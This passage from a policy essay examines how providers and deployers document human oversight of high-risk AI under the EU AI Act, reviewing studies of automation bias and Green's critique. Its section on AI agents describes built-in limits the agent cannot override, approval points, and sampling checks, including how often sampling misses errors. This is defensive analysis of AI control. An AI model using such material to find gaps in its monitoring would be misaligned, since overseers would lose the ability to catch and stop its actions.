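A technical measure could perhaps partly make up for the missing reviewers. If a clearer screen let officials do an equally good review in 7.2 minutes, six people would be enough for version 3.5. Only a trial with reviewers could show whether it would, and the 12-minute condition still applies until the provider has run one.

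Each entry in the documentation should therefore refer to the other. The technical entry could read: "Version 3.5 flags 25% of applications (version 3.4: 15%). The number of reviewers in the entry 'Full review' depends on this share." The organisational entry could read: "Ten reviewers handle 1,200 applications a day with version 3.5, at 12 minutes per flagged case. Recalculate before installing a new version, and whenever the flagged share moves by more than two percentage points." An engineer who changes the flag can then see that it affects staffing, and the manager who plans the rota can see which version it is based on.

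Article 9(4) supports such references because it requires the provider to consider how measures for different requirements interact. For example, the better flag helps with accuracy, but it also takes up reviewers' time, which oversight depends on.

The European Commission's text of Article 13(3)(c) requires the instructions for use to describe changes that the provider had planned at the first conformity assessment. Under point 6 of Annex IV, other relevant changes go into the technical documentation, which the agency has no right to read. An unplanned update could therefore appear in the authority's file without being reported to the manager who has to find four more reviewers. The provider should revise the instructions whenever an update affects an organisational measure, and give the agency enough notice to hire. The provider could also let the agency raise the flag's threshold or stay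 with version 3.4 for a few months.

An update may also change a provider's legal obligations. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply have a grace period, but the European Parliament and Council explain that the full obligations apply if the design changes significantly after that date. It is debatable whether a higher share of flags counts as a significant change, but a provider that had recorded the effect on staffing would at least have some facts to argue from.

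The agency should also send its own figures to the provider. Under Article 26(5), the deployer monitors the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, informs the provider. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on the provider's plan for monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template. Until then, a provider can ask each month for the share of flagged cases, the number of reviewers, and the share of reviews below the minimum time.

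### Forced errors need both halves

For forced errors, the provider's test mode and the deployer's exercise can't replace each other. In AESIA's welfare aid example, the software proposes a range of amounts that doesn't match the family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it.

The mode does little for oversight unless the agency runs an exercise with it. Without the mode, the agency has to invent wrong proposals by hand, and it may not know which mistakes the software tends to make. AESIA wants the deployer to use the mode before the system goes into operation and later as training, in an environment with the same kinds of data and cases as the real one. The provider's entry should therefore list the types of error the mode can produce and explain how the agency can load realistic cases.

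The exercise should contain errors at roughly the real rate, because officials who found an error in every case would soon learn to reject everything. Under version 3.4, 50 of the 180 flagged proposals are wrong, or 28%, so an exercise of 36 cases should include about 10 planted errors. The agency should also count the correct proposals that an official changed, because an official who rejects all 36 catches every error.

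At 12 minutes per case, such an exercise with 36 cases takes one reviewer more than seven hours. Six reviewers need 43 hours in total, which is more than the whole team works in a day. The staffing plan should count training time as well as daily reviews, because otherwise the agency will probably shorten the exercise or skip it.

Ten errors are also too few to estimate an individual reviewer's detection rate precisely. A reviewer who catches eight has a measured rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If the six reviewers together catch 48 of 60, the team's interval is about 68% to 89%, provided the cases are reasonably independent. The results are therefore good enough to judge the arrangement but not to justify dismissing or promoting a reviewer.

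The exercise can also test whether the clearer screen can replace some staff time. Suppose half of the reviewers have 12 minutes per case and the others have 7.2. If both groups catch about the same share of planted errors over enough cases, the provider has evidence that the screen can replace some of that time. If the second group does clearly worse, the provider has evidence that the agency needs the people. The draft prEN 18229-3 has one subclause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which suggests that telling staff about the bias will not count as testing for it. A new version of the software needs a new exercise. Under version 3.5, only 56 of the 300 flagged proposals (19%) are wrong, and the software's typical mistakes may have changed too.

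### AI agents that act quickly

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as searching a register, writing a letter or ordering a payment. Agents put more strain on organisational measures than software that makes one proposal at a time. If an agent took 25 actions on each of the agency's 1,200 applications, it would take 30,000 actions a day. Checking each action for 20 seconds, which is barely enough time to read a letter, would take 28 people six hours each.

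AESIA's guide acknowledges that a human often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many, yet it usually recommends such intervention for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. These positions are easier to reconcile if the provider divides the agent's actions by their consequences, because a refusal may leave the family without rent money, while a search in a register changes nothing for them.

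When nobody will check an agent's actions one by one, oversight has to rely mainly on built-in limits. Recital 73, in the text from AI Act Documents, calls, where appropriate, for operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A payment service that rejects every order above €800 is such a constraint, but a written instruction to the agent never to pay more than that is not, because the agent has to interpret and follow it. The documentation should therefore state where each limit sits and which component enforces it.

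Limits can also give people time to intervene. Suppose the agent can send 20 letters a minute and starts sending a wrong one. If an official needs three minutes to notice and stop it, 60 families receive the wrong letter. With a limit of four letters a minute, 12 families do, although sending 1,200 letters then takes five hours instead of one. Here the technical measure makes the organisational one possible, because without the limit the official would always be too late for most of the families.

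An approval point makes the agent wait until a person agrees. It works best before an action that is hard to undo, provided there are few enough approvals for people to consider each one properly. Its weakness is that the person sees only the end of a long series of steps. If the agent has looked up the tax record of someone with the same name, the proposed amount may still look reasonable. The approval screen should show the records the amount is based on as well as the agent's summary of them, and the entry should identify which parts of the screen the agent wrote.

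For an agent version of the aid software, the provider could set out the arrangement like this:

| Action | Built-in limit | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search registers | Read-only access, for families with an open application | Check a weekly sample of searches |
| Send letters asking for papers | Fixed templates; at most four letters a minute | Watch the totals; stop all letters if something looks wrong |
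| Propose an amount | Nothing above the legal maximum | Review flagged cases in full and confirm the others |
| Order a payment | The payment service accepts only orders that an official has approved | Approve each payment |
| Refuse an application | The agent has no access to this function | Decide from the papers |
| Change its own limits or access rights | The agent's account lacks the right to do so | An administrator makes every change, and a second person checks it |

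Point 1(b) of Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to describe how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems. For an agent, that means a complete list of the registers, mail servers and payment services it can use. An assessor can compare this list with the table. If a service is missing from the table, the provider has described no oversight for it.

Other people's agents can also add to the reviewers' workload. CEN-CENELEC's definition of foreseeable misuse, taken from the Act, includes the results of interaction with other AI systems. If families began using agents to fill in applications, the number might rise from 1,200 to 2,000 a day. At 15% flagged, that is 300 reviews a day, and the agency would again need ten reviewers, even though its own software had not changed. The staffing entry should therefore include the assumed number of applications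 as well as the share flagged.

People are left to review mostly samples, totals and exceptions, and the documentation should make clear how much these can reveal. If 1% of the agent's searches are wrong, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong search, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The entry "A human supervises the agent" would leave out this information. A better entry would be: "An official approves every payment. Nobody checks individual searches before the agent uses them. The agency examines 300 randomly chosen searches a week and suspends the agent's access to a register if more than six are wrong."

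## Does documented oversight work in practice?

Documentation can accurately describe an oversight measure that doesn't help. For example, the entry "An official approves every payment" can be true even if the official approves wrong amounts as readily as right ones. Judging documented oversight requires knowing whether overseers catch errors, whether particular measures help them do so, and whether the documents describe what really happens.

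Whether oversight works also depends on how success is defined. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three ways of doing this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, a person spots a wrong output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone. The aid software's stop function supports handover, and the official's review of each amount supports error detection. Several of the experiments below did not find synergy, so a provider should be cautious about promising it.

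### Do overseers catch errors?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany.

Before that, 528 members of the public had played the role of applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also decided how much to repay a lender whose 100 points had grown to 300. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of recommendation system. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" kind used only age, education, income and an interview score.

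Each of the 1,411 professionals then chose between two applicants twelve times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed or repaid.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The recommendations still changed the overall pattern of choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

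Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. People overrode the fair system in favour of applicants they already preferred, and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only the opposite danger, relying on a system too much. Provider instructions that warn only against automation bias would therefore omit algorithm aversion, and might even encourage prejudiced officials to trust their own judgement more.

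The researchers had also worried that a fair system could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a manager hires a woman only if she is at least 2 points better than the man, and her work would be of quality 7 and his of quality 6. With an accurate system, the manager never hires her. Without one, the manager might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and hire her. In the experiment, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally with and without AI, so this effect did not appear.

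Oversight did not make the choices more profitable either. Lenders with AI support got back 107 to 110 points on average, about the same as lenders without it. They would have received 120 by always following the generic system, which discriminated, and 115 by always following the fair one. An office that judges its overseers only by financial results would therefore give them a reason to follow the discriminatory system.

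The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed these users how much weight the system gave to gender and nationality, and how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. These overseers had, in effect, honest instructions and an interpretation aid, but the system still pushed their choices towards men and Germans. Nobody used the generic system without the warning, so the result might have been worse without it.

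The experiment was quite different from real hiring. The "job" was mental arithmetic, and the professionals knew six facts about each applicant and never met them. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their ordinary work. They generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, which a provider can at least supply.

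Medical experiments give a cleaner measure of error-catching, because the researchers know the right diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested for automation bias among physicians who could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked on six invented cases and were randomly given either sound advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the advice, and those who received the flawed version scored significantly lower. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so a provider could truthfully have described them all as trained.

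The size of the effect varies a great deal. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong; among students, it fell by 9.6. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger drop in an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had first shown ten correct suggestions to build trust in the system, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Experience helped, but a documentation entry requiring "experienced reviewers" would still have left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

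### Why an average can hide the failure

A rise in overall accuracy shows that AI helps people, but not that they catch its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined these separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

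The researchers measured reliance only in decisions where it could change the result. When the physician was wrong and the AI right, physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64.3% of cases. When the physician was right and the AI wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases (31 of 48). A perfect overseer would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, but their average accuracy might still look good if the AI were usually right.

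*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI support. In 477 readings (9.1%), a wrong diagnosis became right. Only 32 (0.6%) lost accuracy, and 12 (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake.

These percentages are shares of all readings, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a correct answer in the face of a wrong AI answer in 17 decisions. That is 2.3% of all 736 decisions, which also looks fairly safe, but 35% of the 48 in which it could have happened. A provider that reports only the share of all decisions can make its overseers look reliable simply because its system seldom errs. The documentation should give both figures,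 with the number of cases behind each.

Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily improve on the machine's performance. *AI Consilium* (2026), reviewing earlier trials, notes that physicians working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone. This weakens any provider's claim that human review adds accuracy. It is a weaker objection to oversight in general, because an official may know things that no record contains, and because Article 14 protects more than accuracy.

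### Which measures help?

Annex IV and Article 13 single out technical measures that help people interpret outputs, but the evidence that explanations help is weak. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and others in which they increased trust in incorrect predictions. *AI Consilium* describes a later study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations may still be worth having for other reasons, such as enabling a family to appeal a decision, but a provider should not list one as protection against errors without testing it.

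Links to sources are a newer kind of interpretation aid, and the dermatology study shows how they can help and harm. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

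Physicians were sensible to use the sources as a clue, because the AI was right far more often when its sources supported it. Problems arose when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not randomly assign convincing and unconvincing sources, so these are associations, and the groups in the bottom row are small. Still, the pattern suggests testing the aid software with two kinds of planted wrong amounts, those whose stated reasons look plausible and those that anybody would question.

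One experiment gives better support for combining a confidence signal with a general accuracy figure. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

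The trial tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so its results cannot separate their effects. Half of the cases also contained an error, a far higher rate than most overseers encounter. The US investigators of the Tempe collision, discussed above, cited research that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, so the benefit might shrink after months of green lights. The light also depends on the other models, so if they all shared ChatGPT's mistake, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong answer. A provider that copies the idea needs to document that possible failure too.

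Even the wording of a warning may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students imagined that they were clinicians and sorted tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some learned that the AI was wrong in 20% of cases, others that it was right in 80%, and the rest received no figure. The researchers conclude that warning people about errors made them less likely to take on the AI's bias. This gives providers a modest reason to write "wrong in about one case in five" rather than "80% accurate", although students doing an imagined task may behave differently from officials handling real cases.

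Official advice also recommends that people form their own judgement before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which doing so improved joint decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians work with an AI on a diagnosis in different ways. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial therefore supports using the AI's opinion in either position, but it does not show that a first human judgement catches more AI errors.

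Training is the organisational measure with the clearest evidence, though that evidence is mixed. Research that Green cites found that training reduces some aspects of automation bias without eliminating it. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial did worse with flawed advice despite being trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the training helped. Clinical training also changes how people rely on AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached 62.5% accuracy when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, and the pattern differed between those who had finished their training and those who had not.

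Support for most organisational measures other than training comes from reasoning and from cases such as the Polish job centres. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, which announced the Joint Research Centre's study in January 2025, recommends technical measures, organisational strategies such as a culture that prioritises fairness, and clear policies for working with AI. The study's experiment varied only the AI. The recommendations are informed advice, rather than measured effects, and draw on the study's interviews and workshops.

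| Measure | What the experiments found | What laws or guidance assume |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | No dependable gain, and sometimes more trust in wrong outputs | Overseers can use them to interpret outputs correctly |
| Accuracy figure with a confidence signal for each case | 7.6 points better in one trial | Overseers who can see uncertainty will act on it |
| Warning about errors | Less adoption of the AI's bias among students | Overseers who know about automation bias can resist it |
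| Own judgement first | Better joint decisions in some experiments | A prior judgement keeps the overseer independent |
| Training | Reduces automation bias but does not remove it | A trained person can oversee the system |
| Minimum review time, workload limits, breaks | Not varied in these experiments | People with enough time catch more errors |
| Authority to override without reprisal | Not varied in these experiments | People who are free to disagree will do so |
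| Escalation, or a second reviewer | Not varied in these experiments | Another person notices what the first one missed |

The assumptions in the last three rows are plausible, and the table does not show that overseers can do without time or authority. But a provider that writes "15 minutes per case" cannot justify that figure with these trials and has to run its own. Green (2021) also listed training, written reasons for overrides and a supervisor's approval of overrides among the practices that researchers should evaluate. Requiring a supervisor's approval could discourage disagreement, as could the escalation rule discussed earlier.

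The US health research agency AHRQ notes that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so.

### Do documents tell the truth about oversight?

A true statement about what overseers can do may still mislead readers about what happens in practice. For example, "Judges can override the score" may be true even if few judges do so, or if most judges who override it make the decision worse.

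Green's survey shows how often official documents stop at the first level. It covers 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. The documents rarely cited evidence that human oversight protects the values they invoked. When they discussed research on how people work with algorithms, they usually raised concerns, particularly about over-reliance.

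Research in several US jurisdictions found that judges frequently overrode risk assessment recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The materials on risk assessment presented overrides as an important safeguard against wrong predictions. In London, police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they really were. A document could have accurately stated that an officer reviewed every match, but readers would have been wrong to find that reassuring.

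Oversight worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of the erroneous scores their screening tool sometimes produced. That tool's documentation also relied on human overrides. Since much the same written assurance accompanied oversight that failed elsewhere, the assurance alone is poor evidence of whether oversight works.

Green's survey covers rules and manuals, not the completed files of individual systems. Public records such as those on the British template are closer to such files, but the funding example showed that they can name the person who approves a result and omit how much time that person has. Under the AI Act, nobody can yet compare files with practice in general, because the duty to produce the files does not apply yet.

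An authority comparing documented oversight with actual practice would need both the documentation and the deployer's records. Logs, rotas and override rates can show whether the deployer carries out the measures. Only planted errors or later corrections can show whether reviewers catch mistakes. If the provider has stated an expected detection rate, the authority can compare the results with it.

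### Checklists and tests with people

Langer and colleagues, in the paper cited above, place methods of testing compliance on a scale from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, for instance that the overseer has received adequate training, that they have been made aware of automation bias, and that the system has a stop button.

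Such a list is cheap and familiar, and an auditor can use it without a laboratory. It works well for checking the stop button but badly for checking training, because the 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial would have passed the training item and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. Langer and colleagues add that no list could be complete, since one could always add another requirement about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

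*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a list that calls for more than ticked boxes. Its guiding questions for Article 14 include how overseers learn to interpret explanations, whether they can adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases, and whether their disagreements feed into later versions. Under one item, the company is asked to document and justify its "technical and organisational transparency measures". Answering this takes thought and requires the company to address both kinds of measure, though the answer would still be the company's own account of them.

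In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which supports overseers better. This is the only approach that measures oversight itself, but it is expensive. It requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a new version of the software or a change of staff may require a new test. The results also may not apply to another workplace.

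The provider of the aid software might want to test whether a new warning raises the share of planted errors that officials catch from 60% to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 350 planted errors in each of two groups, one with the warning and one without. If each official sees ten, the test needs about 70 officials and, at seven hours each, roughly 500 hours of work. The real number would be higher, because one official's ten answers are not independent. A large supplier could pay for this once, but a start-up with three customers might not find 70 officials to take part.

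Some requirements are hard to test with either method. A tester can count mistakes in aid payments because each payment has a correct amount, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so the tester has to choose one before checking whether overseers catch unfair outputs. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, since a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible. Setting a success threshold before the trial, as Article 9(8) requires for testing, makes it harder to justify an arrangement afterwards.

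They suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would not have caught the problem in the ChatGPT trial, where the checklist would have produced a clear but misleading "yes". It seems better to choose the method according to how serious a failure would be. A provider can use a checklist for measures whose failure would make a family wait two days for €30, and test with people wherever its own risk assessment relies on somebody noticing a serious error. To limit costs, it can test one design properly and then give each deployer a short exercise to check that its own staff perform about as well.

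### Green's objection and a reply

Green draws a more radical conclusion from similar evidence. He argues that an oversight policy people cannot carry out is harmful as well as ineffective, because it reassures the public about a system that nobody is really controlling. He attributes the difficulty partly to the task itself, which requires government staff to check the predictions of an algorithm that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

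Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular because the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case the court's worries about errors and bias return.

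Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who oversee the system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The officers had investigated badly, but they had not chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

The newer experiments support Green's doubts about reliability, but they do not support the claim that people cannot oversee AI. The dermatologists kept their correct answers in 31 of 48 cases, and the benchmark figure and traffic light together improved physicians' scores in one trial. Green's argument about the task is also weaker where the overseer has information the system lacks. For example, an official who has just spoken to a family may spot a wrong amount quite easily.

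One reply to Green is that his objection applies to vague promises of oversight, whereas stated, testable measures make a failure visible. Anyone who tests the claim "Reviewers with 12 minutes per case catch at least 65% of planted errors" can find out if it is false, but "A human reviews every decision" can reassure people indefinitely. Green's own proposal partly supports this reply, because it would require government agencies to justify in writing, before they use an algorithm, both the decision to use it and any human oversight they propose, with evidence that the oversight works.

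The evidence partly supports this reply. The trials show that a specific claim about overseers can fail a test, and the dermatology study shows that the right measure can reveal a failure hidden by the average. But none of the trials compared organisations that document oversight in testable terms with organisations that do not. It is reasonable to expect that such documentation leads people to discover failures in practice, but the trials have not shown this.

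Making a failure visible does not correct it. The Detroit police chief knew the error rate, and Uber knew every fact in its hypothetical safety plan before the Tempe collision. Somebody with the power to stop the system has to see the result and have a reason to act on it. Green therefore adds a second stage, in which the public reviews the agency's justification and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Under the AI Act, the technical documentation goes to authorities instead, and Annex IV does not expressly require a test with human overseers. A provider could therefore satisfy Annex IV with measures that nobody has tested on people, which is close to the situation Green describes. The reply supports writing testable entries, but it is a much weaker defence of rules that let providers leave them out.

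It also doesn't address Green's argument that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust system just, and might make it harder to oppose. Documentation proving that officials catch nine out of ten wrong amounts would not settle whether an office should let software propose a family's aid at all. Under Green's scheme, the agency would have to answer that question before it wrote anything about overseers.
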